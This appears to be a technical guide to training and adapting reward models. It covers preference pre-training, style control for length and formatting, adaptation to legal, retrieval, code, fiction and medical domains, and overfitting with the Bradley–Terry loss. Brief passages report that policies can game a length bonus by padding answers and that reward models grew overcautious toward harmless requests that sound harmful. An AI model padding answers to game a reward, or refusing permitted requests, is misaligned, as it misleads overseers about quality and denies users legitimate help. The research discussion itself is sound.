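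About 12.6 million pairs into training, the loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly while the size of its weight updates briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a moment of epiphany and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences, but one spike in one run is weak evidence for that.

The results on the subjective tests are a problem because people most often need reward models to judge taste. The labels came from Chatbot Arena users, the trained annotators behind the HelpSteer2 data set, and GPT-4. With all three sets of labels, the loss soon levelled off or even rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one.

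### Length and formatting

Wang and colleagues suspected that the subjective tests were partly measuring a taste for long, heavily formatted answers. To check, they described the style of every answer by four numbers: its length in tokens and its counts of lists, headings and bold passages. For each pair, they took the difference between the two answers on each number and divided it by the sum. An answer of 300 tokens against one of 100 gives 0.5. After putting the results on a common scale, they combined them with the reward model's scores:

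adjusted difference = α × difference in scores + β₁ × difference in length + … + β₄ × difference in bold passages

α and the four β weights were chosen to fit the test set's labels as closely as possible. If the annotators favour long answers, β₁ accounts for that preference, and the reward model no longer loses points for not scoring long answers higher. Setting the β weights to zero gives the result without style control.

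Controlling for style changed almost nothing for HelpSteer2, which suggests that style had little influence on its annotators. It changed a great deal for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4, and the change grew with more training and larger models. With style control, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind. Style therefore helps explain why the largest model had looked no better than the middle one. But even with style control, the loss didn't fall as the forum data grew, and Wang and colleagues leave open why more pairs stopped helping.

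On held-out Stack Exchange pairs, the reward models scored the longer answer higher more often than voters preferred it. This gap tended to shrink with more data and more parameters, so a short first stage can leave a model with a stronger preference for long answers than the voters had.

This affects best-of-n selection. The team generated 256 answers per prompt with a 7-billion-parameter policy and used reward models from different points in training to pick one. The picks became shorter as training went on. The best stopping point differed between two automated benchmarks. On Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concise answers, the 72-billion-parameter reward model kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge is asked only for the best output from a human perspective, it peaked at 600,000. If users of the target domain want long, detailed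 answers, a large first stage may shift the reward model away from their preferences, and adaptation will have to correct this.

### Adapting with 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs

Wang and colleagues then adapted their models to three public preference sets: HelpSteer2 with about 7,000 pairs, UltraFeedback with about 100,000, and a collection from the RLHFlow project with about 800,000. For comparison, they trained the original Qwen2.5 models on the same sets without the first stage. They trained every model for at least two passes and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs from the same set. Using more than one pass makes the comparison fairer, because the extra training gives the target-only models more opportunity to make up for the missing first stage.

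They tested the results on 18 test sets covering the three kinds above, plus safety. The percentages below are averages of the published style-controlled scores, with every set weighted equally.

| Target pairs | 7B, target-only | 7B, two-stage | 72B, target-only | 72B, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000) | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 76.7 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
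| RLHFlow (800,000) | 78.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.3 |

The first stage raises the average in all six comparisons. At both model sizes, the two-stage model with 7,000 pairs beats the target-only model with 100,000 and comes close to the one with 800,000. For a team that can collect only a few thousand labels, this is the best argument for preference pre-training in the published results. But the three sets differ in quality as well as size, and HelpSteer2 is unusually carefully made, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how many labels the first stage saves.

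The gain also shrinks with more target pairs, as it did in 2021, at least for the 72-billion-parameter model. On the programming part of RM-Bench, the first stage adds 8.55 points to that model's score with HelpSteer2 (from 60.75 to 69.30), but only 1.31 points with the larger RLHFlow dataset (from 72.15 to 73.46). For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain is about the same with 800,000 pairs as with 100,000.

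Wang and colleagues report relative changes, so their tables show the 8.55-point gain as 14%. The paper's headline gains of more than 5% are also relative, and are smaller in points. The next table gives the average change in points for each kind of test.

| Model and target pairs | Subjective | Objective | Adversarial | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, HelpSteer2 | +1.4 | +2.6 | +4.8 | +2.1 |
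| 7B, UltraFeedback | +0.3 | +2.1 | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| 7B, RLHFlow | +0.3 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| 72B, HelpSteer2 | +1.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 | +0.9 |
| 72B, UltraFeedback | +0.8 | +3.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 72B, RLHFlow | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

On objective tests, the large model gains more from the first stage than the small one when target pairs are few, which fits the trends seen during that stage. The small model gains more on adversarial and safety tests, so anyone choosing a model size can't assume that a larger model will benefit more.

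The first stage helps least on subjective tests, but it does improve results there after adaptation, even though more forum data had not improved them before. With HelpSteer2, the large model's agreement with Chatbot Arena users rises from 64.76% to 66.68%. The first stage apparently taught the model something useful about taste that did not show in its scores until the target pairs corrected them.

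With the 72-billion-parameter model, the first stage lowered one of the 18 scores for HelpSteer2, five for UltraFeedback and seven for RLHFlow. The largest of these drops was on RM-Bench's mathematics part, from 87.81 to 86.20 with RLHFlow. With UltraFeedback, the score on RewardBench's hard chat questions fell from 84.54 to 83.00. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on RewardBench's safety part fell from 91.76 to 89.46 with UltraFeedback, and its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell by 1.47 points with HelpSteer2.

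Small drops and gains may be noise, because Wang and colleagues report a single score for each setting, without error bars, and some of the tests are short. All the scores on RM-Bench's chat part are multiples of 1/258, which suggests a test of 258 pairs, so the drop there from 80.23 to 79.46 would be a difference of two pairs. The pattern across the six comparisons is more reliable than any single score, and it suggests that a large model trained on 800,000 good pairs gains little more from the forum data.

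On safety, Wang and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. During the first stage, the models became good at recognising harmful requests but later grew more cautious about requests that only sound harmful, such as a question about weapons in a video game. This caution lowers their scores on tests that reward helpful answers to such requests.

### What style control hides

The scores so far all include style control. Without it, the first stage looks far more valuable on adversarial tests, especially for the smaller model. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model adapted to HelpSteer2:

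| Test | Style-controlled, target-only → two-stage | Raw, target-only → two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, hard chat questions | 81.25 → 83.99 | 62.50 → 74.89 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 78.29 → 82.17 | 51.94 → 65.12 |
| OffsetBias | 78.87 → 86.60 | 63.76 → 82.40 |

On the chat part of RM-Bench, the target-only model scores barely above chance without style control. Style control raises its score to 78%, so its answer scores contain useful information, but a bias toward length or formatting outweighs it. The first stage reduces this bias, and the score without style control rises by 13 points. Even with 800,000 RLHFlow pairs, the first stage adds almost 10 points to the small model's score on this test.

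The raw scores better reflect how a reward model will perform in use. Style control fits its weights to the test labels, which nobody has for new answers, so best-of-n and reinforcement learning normally use the reward model's raw score. A developer who reads only the controlled tables would underestimate how much the first stage helps a model resist padded answers. The effect is less consistent in the 72-billion-parameter model. With HelpSteer2, its raw score rises from 69.41 to 80.26 on the hard chat questions but falls from 77.52 to 75.97 on RM-Bench's chat part.

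Best-of-64 sampling is a more practical test. With HelpSteer2 as the target set, the first stage raised the small model's Arena Hard score from 65.88 to 70.27. With RLHFlow, it raised the Arena Hard score from 72.41 to 74.62 but lowered the Alpaca Eval score from 53.24 to 50.97. That drop disappears when Alpaca Eval is adjusted for length, which again suggests that the judge favors longer answers.

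The main limit of these comparisons is that they only test how well the adapted models judge answers in general. The published tables don't report accuracy on held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback or RLHFlow, which are themselves fairly general sets. A team that adapts a reward model to legal advice or to one company's support tickets mostly needs to know how well it judges new pairs from that domain, where the gain from the first stage could be larger or smaller.

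### Likeness between the broad and target pairs

*GRAM* tests a narrow target more directly. It compares a model trained only on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries with three models trained first on 100,000 unlabelled pairs of answers and then on the same 5,000 pairs of summaries.

| First-stage examples | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with everything related to summaries removed | 67.4% |
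| General, including some summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Accuracy rises as the first-stage data becomes more similar to the target, by 7.3 points from the least to the most similar set, though even the least similar set helps a great deal. A badly matched first stage can do harm, as the scrambled rankings of 2021 showed, but those rankings contradicted the target. The model has less to unlearn after training on unlabelled examples from other subjects, because they do not contradict the target.

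The 10.9-point gain from unrelated examples may partly reflect a weak baseline. Target-only training reached 56.5% after 5,000 pairs, which is close to guessing, and better settings might have narrowed the gap considerably. The differences among the three pre-trained models are more reliable because those models share the same procedure.

A second experiment in *GRAM* includes preference pre-training. After the unlabelled stage, the model trained on 400,000 broad preference pairs and then on a varying number of target pairs. With 3,000 pairs of summaries it reached 75.6%, against 77.8% for a model trained on the full set of 92,000. It therefore used almost 97% fewer target labels and scored about 2 points lower. But the broad set already contained preferences about summaries, so part of the reduction comes from target-like labels that this count excludes. The reduction will probably be smaller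 for a domain that is absent from the public sets.

Choosing a first stage by subject alone may not be enough. Askell and colleagues adapted one model pre-trained on Reddit and another pre-trained on Stack Exchange to the same summaries. Combining the two models' judgements raised accuracy by only about half a point, which suggests that the two sites had not taught them very different things about summaries.

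Adding every available preference pair does not help either. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on almost all the popular open preference sets, separately and then combined, and none of these models did better than one trained on their curated mixture. On a small scale, Cheng and colleagues similarly found that their larger general set produced slightly worse adapted models. Both results favour a smaller first stage with reliable labels over a larger one of mixed quality.

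### The extra data and computing

In all these experiments, the two-stage model was trained on more data and with more compute than the target-only model, so some of its advantage might come from additional training of any kind. The 2021 run with the language-modelling loss alone makes this unlikely for the Reddit pairs, but Wang and colleagues ran no such control for their 15 million pairs.

The 72-billion-parameter model was adapted to HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs of first-stage training. The first 5 million pairs brought a substantial gain. After that, objective scores kept rising fairly steadily, while subjective scores fluctuated. A team that needs a judge of tone or style could reasonably stop at 5 million pairs and spend the rest of its budget on target labels.

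The first stage can take far more computing than the second. Dou and colleagues used 912 high-end graphics processors for about 175 hours to pre-train their 7-billion-parameter reward model, or roughly 160,000 processor-hours. Adapting it to 150,000 labelled examples took 16 processors half an hour, or 8 processor-hours. Target-only training could not use that much computing well, because repeating a few thousand pairs thousands of times would only make the model memorise them. For someone who downloads a general reward model, even a gain of one or two points is worthwhile, because they skip the pre-training. A team planning its own first stage has to consider whether to spend the money on more target pairs instead. If it already has a large model and several hundred thousand good pairs, the results of Wang and colleagues give it little reason to pre-train.

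## Deciding whether a general reward model needs adaptation

A team that has a general reward model can use it as it is or continue training it on preference pairs from the target domain. Adaptation helps when the general model ranks responses wrongly in that domain and the pairs are good enough to correct those rankings.

### A model with one weight

The model in this calculation is an illustration, far simpler than any real reward model. It has a single weight, say the number of points an answer gains for citing a source. The general model's weight differs by δ from the value that suits the target domain. Fitting the weight to n target pairs alone gives an estimate that is right on average but varies from one sample of pairs to another, with variance σ²/n. Adaptation starts at the general weight and moves some of the way towards this estimate:

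adapted weight = λ × general weight + (1 − λ) × estimate from target pairs

expected squared error = (1 − λ)² × σ²/n + λ² × δ²

The model stays unchanged if λ is 1, and the result is the same as target-only training if λ is 0. Developers don't set λ directly, but stopping training early keeps it high. The table uses σ² = 1 and δ = 0.2.

| Target pairs | Error, unadapted | Error, fully refitted | Best λ | Error at best λ |
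|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.71 | 0.029 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.00100 | 0.02 | 0.00098 |

With fewer than 25 pairs, full refitting does worse than leaving the model alone. The break-even number is σ²/δ², so halving δ to 0.1 raises it to 100. The figure of 25 does not apply to a real reward model, which has billions of weights, but the pattern should carry over. The better the general model already fits the domain, the more target pairs a team needs before full refitting improves on it.

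At every sample size, the best λ gives a lower error than either the unadapted model or full refitting. With few pairs, λ doesn't have to be exact. With 10 pairs, any value between 0.43 and 1 improves on the unadapted model. With 1,000 pairs, the risk is staying too close to the unadapted model. Keeping λ at 0.71 then gives an error of 0.020, about twenty times that of full refitting, which is the simplest form of negative transfer.

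Broad preference pre-training adds almost nothing when target pairs are plentiful. With 1,000 pairs, adding it to target training lowers the error from 0.00100 to 0.00098, while adapting the general model lowers its error from 0.040 to 0.00098. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that gains in their largest model shrank as the target sets grew.

The formula also assumes that the target labels are right on average. If they share a fault that shifts the estimate by 0.3, full refitting has an error of at least 0.09, more than twice that of the unadapted model, however many pairs the team collects. Such faults occur in several of the domains below.

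### Legal tasks

LegalRewardBench, which Huang and colleagues released in October 2026, allows a fairly direct comparison between a general reward model and models trained on legal pairs. Its test set has 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote marking criteria for each task. The team scored the answers using rules or a language model, and kept only pairs where a human checker agreed with the automatic preference.

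The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of judges built on two language models. A scalar reward model is the usual kind, with a reward head. A trained generative judge writes its verdict as text, like a prompted judge, but is trained on preference pairs.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 75.69 | 65.78 |
| Prompted judge that also sees a reference answer | 82.26 | 71.11 |
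| Scalar reward model, 6,000 legal pairs | 68.44 | 73.03 |
| Scalar reward model, 39,000 legal pairs | 72.95 | 72.58 |
| Trained generative judge, 6,000 legal pairs | 76.15 | 63.82 |
| Trained generative judge, 39,000 legal pairs | 78.96 | 70.81 |
| General reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 78.14 | none tested |

On Qwen3-8B, the general reward model beat the scalar model trained on 39,000 legal pairs by five points. With a test of this size, chance can move a score by about two points either way, so the five-point gap is probably real, but the generative judge's 0.8-point lead over the general model could easily be chance. On Qwen2.5-7B, which was a weaker judge to begin with, legal training raised accuracy from about 66% to 73%, and the first 6,000 pairs produced all of that gain.

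The legal training pairs may have been too easy. For each training question, Huang and colleagues sampled six answers from two language models and paired the best with the worst. The test pairs come from about 30 models, and the team left out pairs whose winner was too obvious. A model can learn to separate the best of six answers from the worst without learning much about closer cases.

Both kinds of legal model started from a language model, so these results don't test the two-stage sequence. In the one-weight model, adaptation with a well-chosen λ would have beaten both the general model and target-only training if the labels were sound, but it is unknown whether it would have done so in the legal case.

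The benchmark shows a risk in choosing a general model by its reputation. Liu and colleagues built one version of Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3-8B and another on Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama version averages 85.8% on seven general benchmarks and the Qwen version 79.3%, but on the legal pairs the Llama version scores 70.85% and the Qwen version 78.14%. Qwen also leads by about eight points when the underlying language models are prompted as judges, so the difference on legal pairs probably comes from what each had learned about Chinese law before any preference training.

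*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small benefit from legal training. The team trained three scalar reward models on Qwen3-8B, one each for legal writing style, legal content and the chain of reasoning, and compared them with the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on the same base model. In the style test, the reward model has to pick a reference text over a machine-written one. In the other two tests, it picks one of five answers and is scored on the quality of its picks.

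| Test | Legal reward model | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 81.75 | 78.50 |
| Content | 66.32 | 68.04 |
| Reasoning | 50.46 | 50.19 |

Legal training helped most with style, where a court judgment differs most plainly from a chatbot's answer. But fixed rules that compare a text's vocabulary and sentence lengths with those of real judgments scored 79.00 on style, so a team that only cares about style could use them instead of either model. On content, the legal model was better than the general model at finding the right statute but about five points worse at predicting court sentences and analysing cases. It had only 2,244 training pairs for content, which may be too few to replace what the general model had learned from millions.

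### Answers that must follow documents

The general models come close to the legal ones because a good legal answer resembles a good answer of any kind. In other domains the general preference is wrong. For example, when a language model has to answer from retrieved documents and they don't contain the answer, it should say so instead of guessing.

In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) used ContextualJudgeBench, a test of 2,000 pairs, to examine how reward models judge such refusals. When the documents lacked the answer, Llama-3.1-8B as a prompted judge preferred the refusal in 43.2% of pairs. An earlier Skywork reward model, which started from the same language model and was trained on 80,000 general pairs, preferred it in only 8.0%. These figures understate the drop because the prompted judge had to pick the refusal in both orders, so it would score 25% by guessing, whereas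 a scalar reward model would score 50%. The reward model's 8% means that general training had taught it a consistent preference for answering.

Coman and colleagues then trained four reward models on 4,000 pairs of answers to questions that came with documents. In about one pair in ten, the better answer was a refusal. The new models preferred the refusal in 66% to 83% of the test pairs where it was the better answer. Their overall accuracy was 70.0% to 75.2%, compared with 59.7% for the best general scalar model. A few hundred pairs were apparently enough to teach the models to prefer a refusal when it was the better answer.

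These models also started from language models, and they didn't score highest on every measure. On the completeness of summaries, the earlier Skywork model scored 72.9% and the best of the new models scored 66.9%. Adaptation is attractive in this situation because it might correct the preference about refusals while keeping the general model's better judgement of summaries.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) combined the two problems in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They wrote 1,220 pairs about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria for a benchmark also named LegalRewardBench, which is unrelated to the Chinese one. They used language models without a reward head and scored each answer by the probability of its words. Training used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The table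 shows results for Ministral-8B.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on legal pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3 |
| 1,600 general pairs with documents | 67.6 |
| 940 legal pairs with documents | 61.9 |
| Both | 66.0 |
| Legal pairs, balanced for length | 81.8 |
| Both, with the legal pairs balanced for length | 84.9 |

The general pairs helped more than the legal ones, although the test has only 280 pairs and the margins of error overlap. The problem with the legal pairs was that refusals averaged about 11 tokens and attempted answers about 100, so a model could fit many of the labels by learning about length instead of the documents. Franzone and colleagues rewrote the refusals and the worse answers to make the lengths similar, and accuracy rose by about 20 points. Part of that gain may be spurious, because they had rewritten the test pairs in the same way, and a model can learn to recognise rewritten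 text.

Tests on American law show more clearly what the model learned from retraining. On yes/no questions about housing statutes, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. The original model had answered yes to almost everything, while the retrained one relied more on the statute. On 117 bar exam questions, which require more legal reasoning, accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 60.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. About a thousand legal pairs can train a model to follow the text it is given, but probably not teach it much law.

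### Code, fiction and medicine

General reward models have done badly as the reward for programming. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with reinforcement learning on 24,000 programming problems that came with verified tests. It compared three rewards: passing the tests, scores from the general model Skywork-Reward-V2, and scores from its own reward model, trained on code pairs. The table gives the average percentage of correct solutions on four benchmarks.

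| Reward | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| Code reward model | 38.56 | 43.35 |

The team built its training pairs from programs that a policy had written during an earlier reinforcement learning run, so the pairs contain the kinds of mistakes a policy makes in training. Each pair ranks a program that passed every test above one that failed any. The pairs may not explain the whole gain, because the team also gave code with syntax errors a reward of zero. Still, when the team extended training to 44,000 problems, the run that used the general model, Skywork-Reward-V2, collapsed, and the team could report only its best result from before the collapse.

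Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, tested more than 50 existing reward models on the correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security of code, and found them limited on everything except correctness. They responded by collecting more than 350,000 code pairs, some from changes that programmers had merged on GitHub. A team that wants secure or readable code should test a general model on those qualities separately, because a model that scores well on correctness may still judge them poorly.

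For fiction, training on pairs from the target domain worked clearly better than prompting. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built 43,827 training pairs for *LitBench* from a Reddit community where users write stories from prompts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs matched readers' votes in 78% of test pairs. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched them in 73%, and small open models in 56% to 60%. Newer judges may have narrowed the gap.

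How the pairs were chosen mattered more than how many there were. Fein and colleagues paired two stories only if the one with more votes was posted later, so its lead couldn't come from having been on the site longer. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won half the time. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without either precaution levelled off at about 65% accuracy. Trained on over a million pairs controlled for time but not length, it reached 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

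The same weakness appears in medical labels. Because doctors' judgements are expensive, developers often treat the reference answer as the better one in each pair and a model's answer as the worse one. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes the result in models that answer questions about medical images. Reference answers are often shorter and more structured, so the models learned to imitate that style. Accuracy on the preference pairs rose, but medical accuracy did not. Adaptation to a target set built this way can therefore look successful even if the model has learned nothing about medicine.

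The medical experiments in *GFRIEND* (2025) use 3,000 training pairs and start from a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rather than a general reward model. Cai, Coman, Fein and their colleagues also started from language models. These results are therefore better evidence of how far a domain departs from general preferences than of how much a general reward model would gain from adaptation. Developers have to measure that gain with their own preference pairs.

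### Measuring the general model

The easiest step is to score the general model and two or three other reward models on held-out preference pairs from the target domain. If accuracy is near 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 points with 200 pairs and about 2.5 points with 1,000. Both answers in each pair should come from models similar to the policy.

Developers should split the target pairs by type of task before drawing conclusions, because an average can hide a weakness limited to one type. The Skywork model that Coman and colleagues tested scored 59.4% overall, but it scored 92.8% on refusals when the documents contained the answer and 8.0% when they didn't.

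The next step is to compare the model's accuracy with the agreement between annotators. Many teams treat that agreement as the highest accuracy a model can reach, but the true ceiling is higher. Suppose each annotator picks the better answer with probability c and they make their mistakes independently. Two annotators then agree with probability c² + (1 − c)². A perfect model agrees with one annotator's labels with probability c, which works out as

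ceiling = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If annotators make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every pair, 70% agreement between two annotators limits a reward model's accuracy against one annotator's labels to 82%. The limit is 89% at 80% agreement and 95% at 90% agreement. These figures are only a guide, because annotators share some mistakes and find some pairs harder than others.

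In a double-blind check of LegalRewardBench, two annotators agreed on 79% of pairs, which suggests an accuracy ceiling of about 88%. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 78%, so it has about ten points of room to improve. The real ceiling is probably higher, because Huang and colleagues had removed pairs on which the checker disagreed with the automatic label. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 86.85% as a prompted judge, and 91.81% when it also saw reference answers.

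The room for improvement varies by task. Annotators agreed on 96% of legal writing pairs, and the general model scores 73% there. In the analysis of facts and evidence, they agreed on 65%, and the model scores 84%. A team with money for more labels would do better to spend it on legal writing, although each of these agreement figures seems to rest on a few dozen pairs at most.

Low agreement among raters can mean carelessness or real differences in taste. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who voted on chatbot answers. A Bradley–Terry ranking of the chatbots from one person's votes had an average correlation of 0.04 with the ranking from everyone's votes. With Elo ratings, another way of turning votes into a ranking, the correlation was 0.43. Because the voters were the same, this large difference suggests that some of the apparent disagreement comes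 from the ranking method.

A more direct check is to show annotators some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Annotators who contradict their earlier choices are adding noise, and more careful instructions may help. If they repeat their choices but disagree with each other, their tastes differ, and no single score can satisfy all of them. In that case, the team has to decide whose preferences the reward model should follow before training begins.

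### Finding the cause of the errors

If the model falls well short of the ceiling, someone should read the pairs it gets wrong, because the remedy depends on the cause of the errors.

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different preferences | Errors lean one way, and accuracy on some type of pair is far below 50% | Adaptation, sometimes with few pairs |
| Missing knowledge | Accuracy stays near 50% and rises when the judge sees a reference answer | Reference answers, documents or a larger language model |
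| Noisy labels | New annotators often side with the model | Better labels |

The refusals in Coman and colleagues' work are a clear case of different preferences. A model with 8% accuracy could reach 92% by reversing its choices, so it can already tell the two kinds of answer apart. It only ranks them in the wrong order, which is easy to correct with target pairs.

Sometimes the difference is only about length or formatting. A developer can check this by fitting the style control of Wang and colleagues to some of the target pairs. If it recovers most of the lost accuracy on the remaining pairs, the developer can add the same adjustment to the score without retraining the model. This is reasonable for best-of-n but risky in reinforcement learning, because a policy can easily gain a fixed length bonus by padding its answers.

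Giving a judge reference answers helps show whether it lacks knowledge. On LegalRewardBench, they raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B as a prompted judge from 76% to 88% on tasks that test knowledge of the law, but made no real difference on legal writing (70.6% without them and 69.0% with them). The model therefore gets statutes wrong largely because it doesn't know the answer, while its drafting mistakes have some other cause. Preference pairs are an inefficient way to teach the missing facts, since each pair shows only which answer is better, not why.

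The model may also lack information that the annotators had. When Coman and colleagues trained their largest reward model without the retrieved documents, its accuracy fell from about 75% to 57%. A reward model has the same problem if it scores a support answer without the product manual, or a summary without the original text. Adding the documents to the input may solve this, so it is worth checking for missing documents before collecting any pairs.

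To look for noisy labels, a team can give new annotators a hundred pairs that the model got wrong, mixed with a hundred that it got right, without showing them the original labels. If they agree with the model on half of its supposed errors, the labels need correcting, and adaptation would mostly teach the model to copy mistakes. The team should also count how often the longer answer wins, and check whether one answer in each pair comes from a person and the other from a machine. Relabelling won't reveal those faults, because each label may be correct even though the set as a whole rewards a shortcut.

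### When a program or a prompted judge is enough

A team may not need a reward model if correctness is all that matters and a program can check it. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the smaller policy scored almost eight points higher with tests than with the general reward model. It scored another 1.5 points higher with the code reward model, but the researchers needed tests to label that model's training pairs. Such a model is most useful for problems that have no reliable tests. On the larger set of 44,000 problems, it raised the smaller policy's average to 39.6% without running any tests. It also picks the best of several programs about ten times faster than methods that write and run tests.

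Rewarding only the final answer can leave the rest of the response unimproved. Cai and colleagues compared two ways of continuing to train a legal policy that averaged 60.6 on five tasks. Rewarding correct final answers left the average at 60.9, as the policy improved at finding statutes but lost six points in financial calculations. Reinforcement learning with their legal reward model raised the average to 66.7. They didn't try a general reward model for this training. Skywork-Reward-V2, a general model, might have done as well, since it was slightly better than theirs at picking answers.

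A strong prompted judge is often the best choice when the domain depends on knowledge. Huang and colleagues recommend one for legal work, and in a small best-of-4 test, judges that ranked higher on the benchmark mostly selected better answers. Giving the judge a reference answer helped more than any other change they tried. Letting it reason before its verdict usually added less than two points. Asking it to write its own marking criteria first had mixed results and lowered Kimi-K2.5's score by almost nine points.

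Prompted judges seem less reliable on matters of taste. In fiction, readers' votes were hard to predict from instructions, and reasoning didn't help. Fein and colleagues trained a generative judge to write an explanation before choosing a story, and it was 72% accurate, compared with 78% for trained models that gave no explanation.

A judge may also require too much compute. To compare eight answers in both orders, it has to read 56 pairs and write a verdict on each, while a scalar reward model scores the eight answers in eight short passes. The difference hardly matters for a weekly evaluation, but it matters for reinforcement learning, where the policy may write millions of answers. In that case, a team can have the judge label target pairs and train a reward model on them, but people should check a sample of the labels first. A scalar reward model trained from Qwen3-8B on the 39,000 legal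 pairs that GPT-5.2 had scored did worse than simply prompting Qwen3-8B.

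## Fitting a small target set without overfitting

When target pairs are scarce, adaptation may last only a few dozen steps. Each step can correct a wrong preference, but it can also fit a pattern that appears in those few pairs by chance. Developers control this overfitting through the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes over the pairs, the stopping rule and the choice of weights to update.

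### Published settings

The table compares the settings of four teams, three of which trained the two-stage models described above. The fourth team, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (*HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2025), trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on new preference labels for the HelpSteer2 prompts.

| Team | Target set | Pairs per batch | Steps per 1,000 pairs | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
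| Askell and colleagues | Learn to Summarize, HellaSwag | 32 | 31 | 1 |
| Askell and colleagues | Ethics | 32 | 31 | 4 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Four simulated domains | 64 | 16 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 128 | 8 | At least 2 |
| Wang and colleagues | UltraFeedback, RLHFlow | 512 | 2 | At least 2 |
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | HelpSteer2-Preference (6,766 pairs) | 128 | 8 | 1 |

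Small datasets need small batches mainly because large batches leave too few training steps. With 512 pairs per batch, a pass over HelpSteer2 would take 14 steps. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues raise the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, so most of the pass would run below the full learning rate.

The teams differ more on the learning rate. Askell and colleagues cut it to a tenth of its first-stage value for adaptation, while Cheng and colleagues used 1e-6 in both stages. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried 1e-6, 2e-6 and 3e-6. In their main comparison, Bradley–Terry models that started from a language model did best at 2e-6 or 3e-6, while those that started from a network already trained to score answers did best at 1e-6. This pattern didn't hold for every variant of the training data. Also, 1e-6 was the lowest rate they tried, so a lower one might have worked better. A developer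 whose general model was trained at 3e-6 could reasonably start adaptation at 1e-6 and also try a third of that.

Papers differ on how many passes to make over the target data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that more than one pass raised the held-out loss drastically and lowered the RewardBench score. The WorldPM team made at least two passes over ratings of the same answers, but kept the version with the lowest held-out loss, which may have come from the first pass. Askell and colleagues made four passes over the Ethics sets because accuracy kept improving. Those questions have one accepted answer, so their labels may contain less noise for a model to memorise. One pass is a sensible default for human preferences, but a longer run does no harm if the developer saves intermediate versions and is willing to go back to an early one.

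### Why the Bradley–Terry loss overfits

After a reward model ranks a training pair correctly, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. Wider gaps can raise the loss on held-out pairs, because the model misranks some of them and the loss on a misranked pair grows with the gap.

Suppose a model ranks every training pair correctly but misranks 20% of held-out pairs, and the two scores differ by the same amount in every pair. The table shows the effect of increasing that difference.

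| Gap | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 80% |
| 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 80% |

The held-out loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, where the model assigns 80% probability to its own choice and is right 80% of the time. Increasing every gap from 2 to 4 leaves the accuracy at 80% but raises the held-out loss from 0.53 to 0.82, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives all answers the same score.

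Wrong labels make overfitting worse because they get the most weight in the gradient when the model is confident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this property of the loss as an implicit way of concentrating on hard examples, but in a small set that the model sees repeatedly, many of the hard examples are annotator mistakes. When the model's scores for the two responses differ by 2, a pair whose label contradicts the model gets about 7 times the weight of one whose label agrees with it. When the scores differ by 4, it gets about 55 times the weight. Late in training, a handful of wrong labels can therefore influence the model more than hundreds of correct ones.

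Removing doubtful pairs can therefore help more than keeping every expensive label. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five people judge most pairs and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even the three closest judgements were far apart. When they put those pairs back, the RewardBench score of their best training recipe fell from 93.7 to 92.7.

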